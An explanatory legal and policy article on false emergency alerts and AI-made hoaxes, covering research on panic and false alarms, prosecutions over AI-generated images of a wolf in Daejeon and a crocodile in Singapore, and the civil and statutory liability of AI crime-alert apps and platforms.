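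The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *Slate* in 2013 that the panic was largely a myth. They pointed to a telephone survey from the night of the broadcast, in which only 2% of respondents were listening to Welles. They also argued that newspapers exaggerated the reaction because radio was taking their advertising. Respondents to Cantril's poll had already had weeks to read those newspapers. His detailed interviews covered just 135 people, most of whom he chose because the programme had upset them.

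Cantril's figures count people who were frightened, not people who fled, so they would not establish a mass panic even if they were right. His evidence about phone calls is more useful. The fictional Martians landed in New Jersey, and he reported that call volume in the north of the state was 39% higher than usual during the hour of the broadcast. Some of the callers were presumably milling, which means checking a warning with other people before acting on it.

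### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Hara said the false missile alert "severely degraded" public trust in Hawaii's emergency agency and its warning systems. The CDC researchers found people asking on Twitter how they could believe another missile warning. But people who say they distrust alerts might still take shelter at the next one.

False alarms generally don't cause people to disregard later warnings, according to wider disaster research that DeYoung described in the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Her own respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. This suggests that the false alert reduced trust most in alerts of the same kind, but respondents were only predicting how they would react.

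Studies of actual behaviour disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the next storm. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States and found more deaths and injuries in areas with higher rates of false warnings. They could not observe whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it, but that is the most obvious explanation.

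The frequency of false alarms may explain much of the difference. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings at the time were false alarms, and people who have repeatedly taken shelter for nothing have good reason to ignore the next warning. Hawaii residents received one false missile alert, followed by a full public explanation. When police training accidentally set off sirens on Oahu in September 2019, some residents were frightened again, which suggests they had not learned to ignore all warnings.

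The tornado study supports the FCC's concern about repeated misuse of alert tones better than the Hawaii evidence does. A prosecutor would have much more trouble proving that a single hoax made people ignore a later warning.

### Which harms are foreseeable?

A false alert can meet a law's requirement of foreseeable harm even if panic was not foreseeable. Suppose someone posts a fake picture of a leak at a chemical plant, and 20,000 people in the nearby town see it. If only 1% of them call the emergency number, those 200 calls could overwhelm a small call centre.

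Calls for information are the easiest harm to predict, because people commonly seek more information before acting on an alert (a behavior called milling), and calling is one way to do it. Responders would likely be diverted too, since dispatchers cannot ignore a reported leak merely because it might be false. In Hawaii the police knew within three minutes that there was no missile, so the case probably understates how much police time a local hoax could waste. The murder confession on KROQ, which occupied detectives for ten months, is better evidence of how much time can be lost.

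The FCC lets broadcasters presume that the public will behave rationally. Most of what people did during Hawaii's false missile alert was rational for someone who believed a missile was coming, so the presumption helps hoaxers less than it may seem to. It makes sense for a mother to call her children when she thinks they may die in 15 minutes. If 50,000 other parents do the same, the network jams, even though each parent acted reasonably. The presumption would help a broadcaster more if the only harm came from irrational behavior, such as driving at 100 miles per hour.

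Distress is the best-measured harm from Hawaii's false missile alert, but two days of anxious tweets would probably not satisfy the FCC's hoax rule. Section 179 of the UK's Online Safety Act covers psychological harm, but only if the sender intended it, and the Hawaii studies cannot show intent. They would help a prosecutor mainly by making it harder for someone who faked a missile warning to claim they never imagined it would frighten anyone.

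Heart attacks are harder to deal with. Nobody can predict that a particular listener will have one, but among more than a million frightened people, somebody might. Whether a heart attack is foreseeable therefore depends on whether a court considers the particular victim or victims in general. Either way, it would be difficult to prove that the false alert caused the heart attack.

### From official alerts to social media posts

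Only 28% of Ling and Oppegaard's respondents immediately believed the false phone alert sent in Hawaii in 2018. It arrived with a distinctive sound on a channel reserved for emergencies, and most people there had no reason to suspect that it could be wrong. A stranger's social media post making the same claim would probably convince fewer people, because an official alert is more authoritative than almost any post.

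But that 28% is not an upper limit for every hoax. A fire at the local hospital is a less extraordinary event than a nuclear attack, so a resident who would doubt a stranger's claim about a missile might readily believe a picture of smoke above a familiar building, particularly if a neighbour had forwarded it.

The alert also reached nearly everyone at once and included instructions to act immediately. A post usually spreads over hours and may contain no instructions, so the calls it prompts would be less concentrated. A statewide network failure would therefore be much less likely, but calls could still overwhelm the switchboard of the hospital in the picture if it had only four lines.

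A false post is harder to correct than a false alert. Hawaii's agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, but it could send it to the same phones that had received the alert. Nobody has a list of the people who saw a picture in a dozen group chats, so some of them might get the correction the next day and others might never get it.

AI-generated content could also interfere with milling, the search for confirmation before acting. During the 2018 Hawaii alert, people who searched Twitter soon found a member of Congress saying that the alert was false. A hoaxer with an image generator can now produce five pictures of the same invented fire from different angles and post them from different accounts. Someone who saw one picture and looked for a second source would find four more fakes. The Hawaii studies cannot show how often this would work, but police files on recent AI hoaxes give some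 idea of how people react to the pictures.

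## What happened when police used these laws against AI-made hoaxes?

Once police knew who had made an AI hoax, they usually found an existing offence that covered it, without needing a law about AI. In December 2026 a Singapore court jailed a man for five weeks over an AI-made picture of a crocodile, and in April South Korean police arrested another man over an AI-made picture of a wolf. It is harder to say how much damage the pictures did and whether the men who made them could have expected it.

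### The wolf in Daejeon

On 8 April 2026 a two-year-old wolf named Neukgu dug his way out of O-World, a zoo in the South Korean city of Daejeon. A primary school closed, and the local government sent hundreds of firefighters, police officers and troops with drones and thermal cameras to find him. *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star, says he slipped away despite several sightings. Searchers caught him on 17 April after a tip about a wolf in a park.

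On the day of the escape, a man in his forties used generative AI to make a picture of a wolf trotting through an intersection near the zoo. Once the picture reached the search authorities, the city sent an emergency text telling residents that the wolf had gone towards that intersection. Search teams combing the hills near O-World hurried to the Sajung-dong neighbourhood instead. City officials then used the picture in a briefing, and the fire service used it in its announcements, according to Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested*. Major news outlets also published it, including AFP, which later withdrew it.

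Police found the man by comparing the picture with security camera footage from around the zoo, then checking his use of AI programs and his upload history. They arrested him on 23 April on suspicion of obstructing official duties by deception, the Article 137 offence. He admitted it and said he did it for fun.

News searches in Korean and English found no reports of an indictment or verdict as of early December 2026. The case may still be open, or it may have ended without press coverage.

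### Did the picture cost nine days?

The police told AFP that this one image had delayed the wolf's capture by "as many as nine days". Neukgu was loose for only nine days in all, so a nine-day delay would mean that searchers would have caught him on the day he escaped if nobody had posted the image.

That seems unlikely. Hundreds of people with thermal cameras failed to catch the wolf for more than a week, and they missed him even after other sightings. If they would otherwise have caught him in six days, the picture delayed the capture by three. If they abandoned the false lead after an afternoon and the wolf was never in the hills they had left, it might have delayed them by a few hours.

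The police could be right that the picture caused a long delay. It appeared on the first day, when the wolf had had the least time to travel, and a search that loses an animal early may spend days finding it again. But nobody can work out the length of the delay without knowing when searchers stopped believing the picture and where the wolf was in the meantime, and neither news report gives those facts. "As many as nine days" is best read as the largest delay that was arithmetically possible.

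The emergency text and the relocated search should be enough to meet the Supreme Court of Korea's test for obstruction, so prosecutors don't need to prove a nine-day delay. The length of the delay would matter more for sentencing, and a court should be wary of punishing a man for nine lost days on this evidence.

His intention could be harder to prove than the obstruction. He put the picture online, and neither report says he sent it to the police. A defence lawyer could argue he meant to amuse strangers, not to deceive officials. But hundreds of people were looking for the wolf that day, and anyone who posted a realistic sighting near the zoo had reason to think a searcher would see it.

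Unlike most hoaxes, this one involved a real emergency, and the man invented only the wolf's location. Under a law against false reports of an emergency, he might have argued that his report was true in the part that mattered, since a wolf really was loose. South Korea's offence avoids this problem because it depends on whether the person deceived officials.

### The crocodile in Singapore

The Singapore case involved a 30-year-old landscaper who worked for a contractor of PUB, the national water agency, at Pandan Reservoir, which is popular with kayakers. On 20 August 2026, as a joke, he photographed the water, used a generative AI tool to add a crocodile, and told a colleague that he had seen the animal there.

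The landscaper's supervisor reported the picture, according to CNA's *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results* (2026). PUB and the National Parks Board suspended all water activities, and the parks board hired a specialist to track the crocodile. The landscaper used the AI tool again to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. He confessed only after a PUB employee found screenshots of the AI chat on his phone, according to Chua's court report, *5 weeks' jail for man who used AI to create fake image* (2026).

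PUB went to the police on 21 August, and they arrested him the next day. The reservoir was closed to water sports for parts of two days. Some reports say two days, but *Fake crocodile sighting at Pandan Reservoir investigated by police* (Singh, 2026) reported on the evening of 21 August that activities had already resumed.

On 29 September, prosecutors charged the man with transmitting a false message and obstructing the course of justice. The charge sheets alleged that he had sent the image to one other person, according to *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (Tan, 2026). The obstruction charge was brought because he had deleted the AI-generated pictures from his phone.

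The hoax carried a maximum of three years in prison for sending a false message, while the cover-up carried up to seven for obstruction. TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026) added the two together for its headline. The obstruction charge isn't specific to AI-made hoaxes, and a man who deleted evidence of a burglary could face it too.

He pleaded guilty to the false-message charge in November. On 3 December the court sentenced him to five weeks in jail, about 3% of the maximum for that offence. The judge took the obstruction charge into account, so part of the five weeks may reflect the deleted pictures.

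### Could he have foreseen the search?

The landscaper said he had made the picture for his own amusement and had not expected so much trouble, according to CNA's *Man pleads guilty after AI-generated crocodile image sparks search at Pandan Reservoir* (2026). This did not affect his conviction, because the Singapore offence requires only that the sender knew the message was false. That he had not expected the trouble would have been his best defence under a law that depends on foreseeable harm.

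The defence is unconvincing because he sent the picture to someone who worked with him at the reservoir. Wild crocodiles live in parts of Singapore, so the story was believable, and people who maintain a reservoir have an obvious reason to report a dangerous animal in water where others kayak. His message was therefore likely, though not certain, to lead to a report to the supervisor. The defence would have been convincing if he had sent the picture to a cousin in another country, who would hardly have called Singapore's water agency.

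His second use of the AI tool weakens the defence further. Chua does not say whether it came before or after the supervisor reported the sighting. If it came before, he was making a false safety report more convincing to the person most likely to pass it on. If it came after, he kept the joke going when he knew it had gone wrong.

The first message alone is a doubtful case under the foreseeability standard in the American broadcast hoax rule, but the two deceptions together are a fairly strong one. The Texas test would be easier to meet, because a crocodile report would ordinarily stop people using a public place. In England, section 179 of the Online Safety Act would probably not apply, since he did not intend to hurt anyone. The offence of wasting police time would also be hard to apply, because the water agency, PUB, and the parks board looked for the crocodile, and the police became involved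 only after PUB knew the picture was fake.

This defence was less available to a woman in An Giang, Vietnam, who made an AI picture of a crocodile in a local canal and reported it to the authorities herself. Local officials went out to deal with it. OECD's *AI-Generated Crocodile Image Causes Public Disruption and Fine in An Giang* (2026) records a fine of 7.5 million dong, a little under US$300. The man in Singapore, by contrast, went to jail for deceiving two people at work. The comparison shows that the penalty depends little on the picture, though the two countries' laws differ too much for it to show which hoax was worse.

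### Invented intruders

In the "homeless man" pranks of late 2025, pranksters sent relatives AI-generated pictures of a supposed intruder. The relatives who called the police believed what they were reporting, and officers could then arrive expecting to confront an intruder. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned that the prank wasted their resources and frightened recipients, and police in Ireland also issued a warning.

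The relative commits no offence, because they believe what they are reporting. The prankster's liability depends on whether the law covers causing someone else to make the call. The Texas swatting offence and the Massachusetts 911 offence both do, but Massachusetts also requires malice, which would be hard to prove against a teenager who wanted a funny video of his mother's reaction. In Ireland, section 12 of the Criminal Law Act 1976 covers a knowingly false statement that raises fears for people's safety and wastes police time. Its wording doesn't require the statement to be made to the police, so it seems to fit the prank well.

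Few of these pranks appear to have led to charges. The sheriff's office in Brown County, Ohio, announced charges against juveniles, but juvenile courts rarely publish outcomes. Elsewhere police mostly issued warnings. Warnings were probably a sensible response to the first teenagers who copied the trend, but they would be harder to justify if an officer shot somebody, as happened after the hoax call in Wichita.

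Some people have used the same kind of picture to deceive the police directly. In October 2025 police in St Petersburg, Florida, arrested a woman who had told them that a man had broken into her home and attacked her. She showed them a picture of him, and a detective recognised it as the sort of image used in the TikTok prank. Police said her phone showed that she had made the picture before the supposed attack. They accused her of falsely reporting a crime, the charge to be expected if she had only described the man in words. Whoever made an AI video of a false break-in that appeared in Florida in 2026 could face the same kind of charge if they used it to mislead the police.

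AI images of fires also circulated in 2026, including one of the Marina Bay Sands hotel in Singapore and, in November, one of a hospital in China. Anyone who sent the hotel image knowing it was fake could face the same charge as the landscaper, and China's laws against spreading false reports of disasters could apply to the hospital image.

### Synthetic voices in emergency calls

Swatters were using computer-generated speech before realistic AI video was widely available. In April 2023 the technology site Motherboard reported that an account called Torswats was selling swatting calls against schools and homes, and that the voice on the recordings sounded synthetic. Alan Filion, the teenager behind the account, later pleaded guilty to making interstate threats, a charge that did not require prosecutors to prove what kind of voice was used.

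A synthetic voice may help a caller hide their identity and make many calls, but it is much less clear that it makes the story more convincing. Tyler Barriss used his own voice for the call that led to Andrew Finch's death. When a caller says he has shot his father, the dispatcher has to send officers even if the caller sounds strange, because people in shock often do.

Nobody seems to have published a count of swatting calls made with AI voices. The survey of emergency-call professionals, which NPR reported in June 2026, covers all swatting, so it cannot show how much of the problem is due to AI. The Torswats case proves that one prolific offender used AI voices, but it is little evidence of how common the technique is.

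### Fake police videos made for money

South Korean police have also pursued people over AI videos that caused no emergency response. In July 2026, police in Busan referred a YouTuber in their forties to prosecutors over AI-made videos, including one of supposedly Chinese police officers attacking protesters at Jamsil, in Seoul. They said the YouTuber had earned more than 10 million won (several thousand US dollars) by repeatedly posting false stories about subjects in the news (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *"잠실 시위서 중국인 경찰이 폭력"*).

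Police suspected an offence under the Framework Act on Telecommunications, which punishes people who spread falsehoods for gain. They therefore did not have to find an official whose work the video had disrupted, which is the hardest part of an obstruction case. But the Act would not work against the man who posted the wolf for fun, because he made no money from it.

Another South Korean YouTuber made fake police bodycam videos that drew more than 30 million views, according to the OECD's *YouTuber Arrested for Spreading AI-Generated Fake Police Bodycam Videos and Pornography* (2026). Police arrested the YouTuber, who had also sold AI-generated pornography and taken part in investment fraud. The case is therefore weak evidence of how police would treat someone who had only made the videos.

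### The cases compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Case | Falsehood | Harm | Charge or suspected offence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daejeon, South Korea, April 2026 | Escaped wolf at an intersection | Mistaken emergency text; search moved | Obstructing official duties by deception | Arrest and confession; no verdict found |
| Singapore, August 2026 | Crocodile in a reservoir | Water sports suspended; specialist hired | Transmitting a false message; obstructing justice | Five weeks' jail for the message; second charge considered in sentencing |
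| An Giang, Vietnam, reported June 2026 | Crocodile in a canal | Local officials mobilised | Spreading false information | Fine of 7.5 million dong |
| "Homeless man" pranks, United States, 2025 | Stranger in the house | Frightened relatives; needless police calls | Juvenile charges in Ohio | Mostly warnings |
| St Petersburg, Florida, October 2025 | Intruder who attacked a resident | Police investigation of an invented crime | Falsely reporting a crime | Arrest |
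| Busan, South Korea, July 2026 | Police violence at a protest | Viewers misled | Falsehoods for gain | Referral to prosecutors |
| Torswats, United States, 2022–24 | Shootings and bombs, some in a synthetic voice | Armed responses across the country | Interstate threats | Four years in prison |

The use of AI did not prevent a charge in any of these cases. This offers only limited reassurance, because a case usually becomes public only after police have found a suspect. In Tongyeong, South Korea, an AI-generated picture of a supposed murder suspect spread widely online, disrupted the investigation and forced the authorities to explain that it was fake, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Suspect Image Disrupts Murder Investigation in Tongyeong* (2026). Finding the first person to post such a picture may be much harder than choosing an offence to charge them with.

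### Evidence left by the AI tool

AI made it easier to prove that the makers of these hoaxes knew they were false. If someone's phone contains a chat asking an AI tool to add a crocodile to a photograph, they can hardly claim they thought the photograph was genuine.

These records mattered in Daejeon, Singapore and St Petersburg. They may matter less as hoaxers learn to delete them, although deletion can bring a second charge, as it did in Singapore. They also identify only whoever made the hoax, so a neighbour who found the wolf picture online and forwarded it would have no such record.

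### Cost, credibility and verification

The landscaper in Singapore made the picture with a phone in a few minutes. He probably wouldn't have bothered if it had required skill with photo-editing software. The reduction in effort and skill therefore matters most for hoaxes that people make on a whim, such as those in Daejeon and Singapore, where the explanation was "for fun".

The pictures also showed local places. One was of an intersection near the zoo, and the other was a real photograph of the reservoir with an animal added. Hoaxers used to rely heavily on old photographs from somewhere else, which journalists could often expose by searching for earlier copies, but a newly generated picture has no earlier copy.

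It is less certain that the hoaxes would have failed without a picture. A caller who claimed to have seen the wolf might also have sent some searchers to the intersection. But with only a caller's claim, the city would have had nothing to show at a briefing and the news agencies nothing to publish. The official text then gave the story an authority that the man who made the picture could not have given it, and residents who looked for confirmation would have found that the city, the fire service and the press all agreed.

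In Singapore, PUB ran the crocodile picture through AI detection tools, but the results were inconclusive. An employee settled the matter by looking at the landscaper's phone. In Daejeon, the police compared the picture in that case with security camera footage to find the suspect. The same comparison might have exposed the fake on the first day if searchers could have got the footage quickly enough.

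A member of Singapore's parliament asked how the police and other agencies would verify information from the public as AI fakes became harder to spot. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, replied on 9 September in *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). He said police may order a forensic examination when they investigate edited photographs submitted to mislead the authorities. He also asked people not to submit fakes, warned that they could be prosecuted if they did, and encouraged them to check information with official sources.

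This mostly describes what happens after officials suspect a fake. It offers little to a reservoir manager who has a photograph of a crocodile while kayakers are on the water. The advice to rely on official sources also has a weakness, since official sources in Daejeon repeated the hoax.

In fairness to the minister, there may be no good general answer. Ignoring a real crocodile could kill somebody, while suspending kayaking for a day over a fake one is a nuisance, so officials will often be right to act before they are sure. They can still look for better evidence, even without software that can recognise AI. A manager could clear the water immediately, then ask the witness for the original file, other photographs taken at the same time and the exact spot.

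### Harms that went unpunished

Jailing the landscaper did not pay for the specialist who tracked the nonexistent crocodile, or make up for the lost time on the water. The repayment clauses in the American federal hoax statute would not help a parks department in the same position, because the statute covers only hoaxes about listed crimes, and a loose crocodile is not one of them.

Pranksters also went largely unpunished for the fear they caused. A mother who believes for ten minutes that a stranger is in the house with her child suffers real distress, but the offences that best fit the prank mainly cover false reports and wasted police time. If she rings her son instead of the police and he admits the joke, in many places he may not have committed an offence.

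The Tongyeong picture led to xenophobic speculation about the murderer, and the Jamsil video contained an accusation that Chinese officers had beaten Korean protesters. Laws about obstruction and profit do not address hostility towards a national group, even when that hostility may be the most lasting damage.

City officials and news agencies did more to spread the wolf picture than its maker could have done alone, but they believed it was real.

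## Who is responsible when nobody knew the content was false?

Under most hoax rules, people are liable for a false alarm only if they knew it was false. Those who were merely careless may still face civil claims. The company behind an automated alert service is more exposed to such claims than the neighbour who forwards the alert, the platform that carries it or the developer of the underlying AI model.

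Suppose an app uses AI to turn police radio into crime alerts. At 8:10 one morning, an officer at a vaccination clinic in a high school radios, "We've got shots at the high school, send another unit for traffic." A minute later, 6,000 phones display "Shots fired at high school". Parents ring 911 and race to the school. One runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. A neighbour posts a screenshot, a local radio station reads it out, and a social media platform recommends the post to people nearby. At 8:25 the police tell the app's operator that there was no shooting, but the alert stays up until 10:40.

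Nobody in this example lied, and neither did the employee who sent Hawaii's missile alert. A less demanding law might require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. Negligence is easier still to prove, because it means failing to take reasonable care, even if the person was unaware of the risk.

### People who pass on a false alert

The neighbour believed the alert, so she was not reckless unless she had doubts and ignored them. Even negligence would be hard to show, because a reasonable person might well warn other parents about a school shooting before checking the story.

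The law has good reason to protect people who report a danger they believe in, such as parents fooled by the "homeless man" prank. The Round Rock Police Department's *Viral social media trend causing misuse of emergency services* describes two calls linked to the prank in one weekend, and Police1 reported another in Poole, England. The calls wasted police time, but a parent who believes a stranger is in the house should ring the police.

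Someone with a large audience and time to check has less excuse. Virginia's state police spent "valuable man-hours" debunking viral crime rumours, according to Axios' *Viral TikToks of Virginia kidnappings and serial killer spark panic*. One creator with nearly three million followers posted a video that drew more than a million views. A phone call to the police might have shown that the rumours were false, but American courts rarely hold people liable in negligence for failing to check what they tell the public.

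News organisations have some legal protection when they repeat what officials say. Police in Minnesota announced that they had arrested Ryan Larson over the killing of an officer, then cleared him. *Larson v. Gannett Co., Inc*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes his lawsuit against the media company Gannett over reports by a television station and a newspaper. In 2020 the state's supreme court held that the law protects accurate reports of official news conferences and press releases. The radio station in the school example could not rely on that ruling, because it repeated an alert from an app, not the police. But a defamation claim against the station would be unlikely to succeed, because the alert accused nobody in particular.

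Officials who act on an AI error may have to justify what they did, even if they believed the AI was right. In November 2026, four current and former students sued the police, the school board and a principal in Baltimore County, Maryland, along with Omnilert, which makes an AI gun-detection system. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) summarises their allegations that the system flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun with 90% confidence, that Omnilert's human reviewers missed the mistake and forwarded the image, and that police, many with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched the students. The students claim unlawful detention, which depends on whether the officers had good enough grounds, so sincerely believing there was a gun would not be a complete defence.

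Only someone whom officials have wronged directly can bring that kind of claim. In England, West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot to draft a report that contained false information and led to a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a match in Birmingham, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). The fans could complain about the ban, but a hoax rule would help them only if somebody had known that the report was wrong.

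### Automated crime alerts

In May 2026 a caller told 911 that a murder was in progress in Kannapolis, North Carolina. By the time police established that the call was a hoax, AI-generated posts had spread a false crime alert across social media, according to Hoodline's *AI Hoax Murder Call Sends Kannapolis Cops On Wild Goose Chase* (2026). The caller may have broken the state's law against knowingly giving police false information. Hoodline does not say who ran the accounts. If the posts came from software that monitors police dispatches, its operator may have known no more than the responding officers. A post saying only that a caller had reported a murder would have been true.

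Other false alerts did not begin with a hoax. On 9 December 2025 CrimeRadar, an app that uses AI to summarise emergency radio traffic, falsely reported that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri, according to KMIZ's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025). KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) explains that the app had drawn on dispatches from three other counties and cited a "Genevieve County", which does not exist in Missouri.

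Mishearing causes some of these errors. Futurism's *Radio Slop* reports that in Oregon, CrimeRadar's software turned "Shop with a Cop", a charity event where officers take children shopping for toys, into "shot with a cop". Another app, Citizen, turned a "motor vehicle accident" into a "murder vehicle accident". 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reports that Citizen's AI-written alerts went out before any human had reviewed them.

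Other false alerts result from missing context. In Waco, Texas, an app combined two radio channels during a police training exercise and reported that an officer had been hurt in a shooting, according to KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*. Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* describes how CrimeRadar announced an apartment fire in Longmont, Colorado, although the linked audio gave no location.

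### What the operator knew

At 8:11 the operator in the school example did not know that its alert was false, because no employee had seen it. But it presumably knew that its software makes mistakes. If it sends 1,000 alerts a day and 2% are wrong, it knows that about 20 are false, but not which 20. Knowing the error rate is not enough for a hoax rule that requires knowledge that the particular alert was false, but it could be evidence of recklessness.

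Whether the risk is unjustified depends on what the alert reports. An error rate of 2% might be acceptable for broken-down cars. It is much harder to defend for school shootings, when an employee could listen to ten seconds of audio before the alert goes to 6,000 phones. Public warnings strengthen the case against an operator, because an operator that has read them can hardly claim to be unaware of the problem. KBIA reported that police in Marion County, Ohio, had warned residents about CrimeRadar six days before the Columbia alert.

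A company might argue that it knew nothing because software did the work. In March 2026 a federal judge in California rejected a similar argument in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said that software had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use that software and could not now "claim it had no idea what was going on". Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) criticises the judge for dealing superficially with the question of when a machine "knows" something. The criticism is fair, because a decision to let software check everything may show that a company ignored a risk, but not that anyone knew what a particular ad or alert said.

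The operator's position changes at 8:25, when the police tell it that the alert is false. Under the Texas false-alarm offence, a prosecutor could argue that every phone that received the alert after 8:25 received a report the operator knew was false. The operator would reply that it had merely been slow to delete the alert. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the app had kept sending the alert to new users.

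CrimeRadar told Athol Daily News that someone updates or removes a report when a public safety agency points out a discrepancy. But a Minnesota man, Jeremy Moen, says the app labelled a police call about him as a sex crime and left the label online for two weeks, according to Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation*.

### Civil claims against the operator

The injured cyclist has the best claim in negligence. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm that results when a person reasonably acts on it, including harm to bystanders the speaker should have expected to be endangered. The cyclist would argue that parents predictably drive too fast after such an alert, and that the operator could easily have checked it. In the Columbia case, just comparing the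 county names would have revealed the mistake. The operator would blame the driver who ran the red light.

Other people affected by the alert would find it harder to recover anything. Courts are cautious about claims for fright without physical injury. American governments generally cannot recover the ordinary cost of an emergency response from someone who was merely careless, unless a statute allows it. So negligence law usually provides no compensation for the diversion of police, the harm that hoax rules cover most clearly.

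Disclaimers could help the operator. CrimeRadar describes its alerts as summaries of "potential incidents" and lets users listen to the original audio. A careful user might listen before worrying about a reported car crash, but a mother who receives an alert about a shooting at her son's school will probably ring him first.

Under product liability, the cyclist might not have to prove carelessness, because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But an alert may count as information, not a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to an encyclopedia of mushrooms after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A live crime map conveys information, like the book, but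 can also be used as a tool, like the charts.

The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. But its preamble says information is not a product, so a European cyclist would need to argue that the software was defective, not just that the alert was untrue.

Consumer protection law concerns what a company promised its customers. In May 2026 a survivor of a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued the gun detection company Omnilert because its system had failed to detect the gun. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Gun Detection on Trial* lists claims including defective design, failure to warn of known limitations, negligent misrepresentation and breach of Tennessee's consumer protection law. The survivor cites marketing phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" and alleges that Omnilert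 added warnings about "false alerts" only after the shooting, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

A customer harmed by a false alarm could make similar claims without proving that anyone knew the alert was false. But an operator that never promised accuracy would have a good defence, and the cyclist may never have heard of the app.

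### Platforms and Section 230

The platform that recommended the neighbour's post has a defence that the app may lack. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, as quoted by Reason, no "provider or user" of an online service can be treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a falsehood, the person harmed can generally sue the user but not the platform. The law also protects the neighbour, because she is a "user" who passed on somebody else's words. Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions, but the federal hoax statute requires an intention to mislead, which the platform did not have.

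Courts disagree about whether recommending a post goes beyond publishing it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an overview by a law firm, describes two appeals court rulings from 2019 that protected automated recommendations. In 2024 a different appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. In the school example, the platform's liability could therefore depend on where the cyclist sued.

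In November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed claims against several platforms over the 2022 racist mass shooting in Buffalo. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the court relied on Section 230 for some platforms. For others, including Meta, YouTube and Reddit, it held that the murders were not a foreseeable consequence of how the services were designed. The second reason would be less help to a platform that promotes a false alarm, because the court called the gunman's actions "extraordinary", whereas parents who rush to a school after a false alarm are reacting in an ordinary way.

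Section 230 has also become less effective at ending lawsuits early. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held, in *California v. Meta*, that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply the law. The court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services large and small will face long and expensive cases over what their users say. A small neighbourhood forum might delete a true report of a fire to avoid that expense.

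### Does Section 230 cover a company's own AI output?

Section 230 protects a company only when the information comes from someone else, so a company can lose that protection if it helps create a falsehood. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements in the fraudulent ads, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a suit that accused Meta only of using algorithms to amplify scam ads. Technology & Marketing Law Blog notes that the *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when the judge held that federal securities law barred their claims.

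Several other developments favor the same conclusion as *Bouck*. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, believes it does not cover what a chatbot generates, Reason reports. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a suit against Google alleging that its chatbot invented sexual assault allegations against him. The judge said the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Munich court, applying German law, ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries and held that the summaries were Google's own content, Techdirt reported.

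AI companies can reply that their systems only rearrange what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, an article from the law firm that represents Starbuck, argues that this defense should fail if the falsehood did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. The firm has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is persuasive and fits the school alert well. If the app had played the officer's words unchanged, its operator would have had a good claim to protection. But the officer never said anyone had fired a gun. The software added that, so the operator should not be able to treat it as someone else's information.

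No American court has settled this question. Crowell & Moring wrote in August 2026 that courts had yet to decide it for features that summarise or transform other people's content.

### Platform duties in Britain and the EU

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal content quickly once they know about it, including messages that amount to the Act's false communications offence. But a message counts as illegal only if the platform has reasonable grounds to infer that the sender had the required mental state, so the neighbour's screenshot does not count, however many parents it frightens. For content from a bot, platforms must consider the mental state of whoever can be assumed to control the bot. An operator therefore cannot avoid responsibility just because its software posted the message, but an operator who made an honest mistake would still not have committed the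 offence.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a platform that unknowingly stores illegal content, provided that it acts quickly once it finds out. The Act does not itself make falsehoods illegal, so this protection matters only where another law does. The Act may be more useful against the largest platforms. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce certain "systemic" risks from their services, including foreseeable harm to public security. A regulator could use that duty against a platform that repeatedly promoted false disaster reports, without having to prove that anyone had lied. The duty would not suit a case about one mistaken alert in one town, and it does not apply to a crime app with fewer users.

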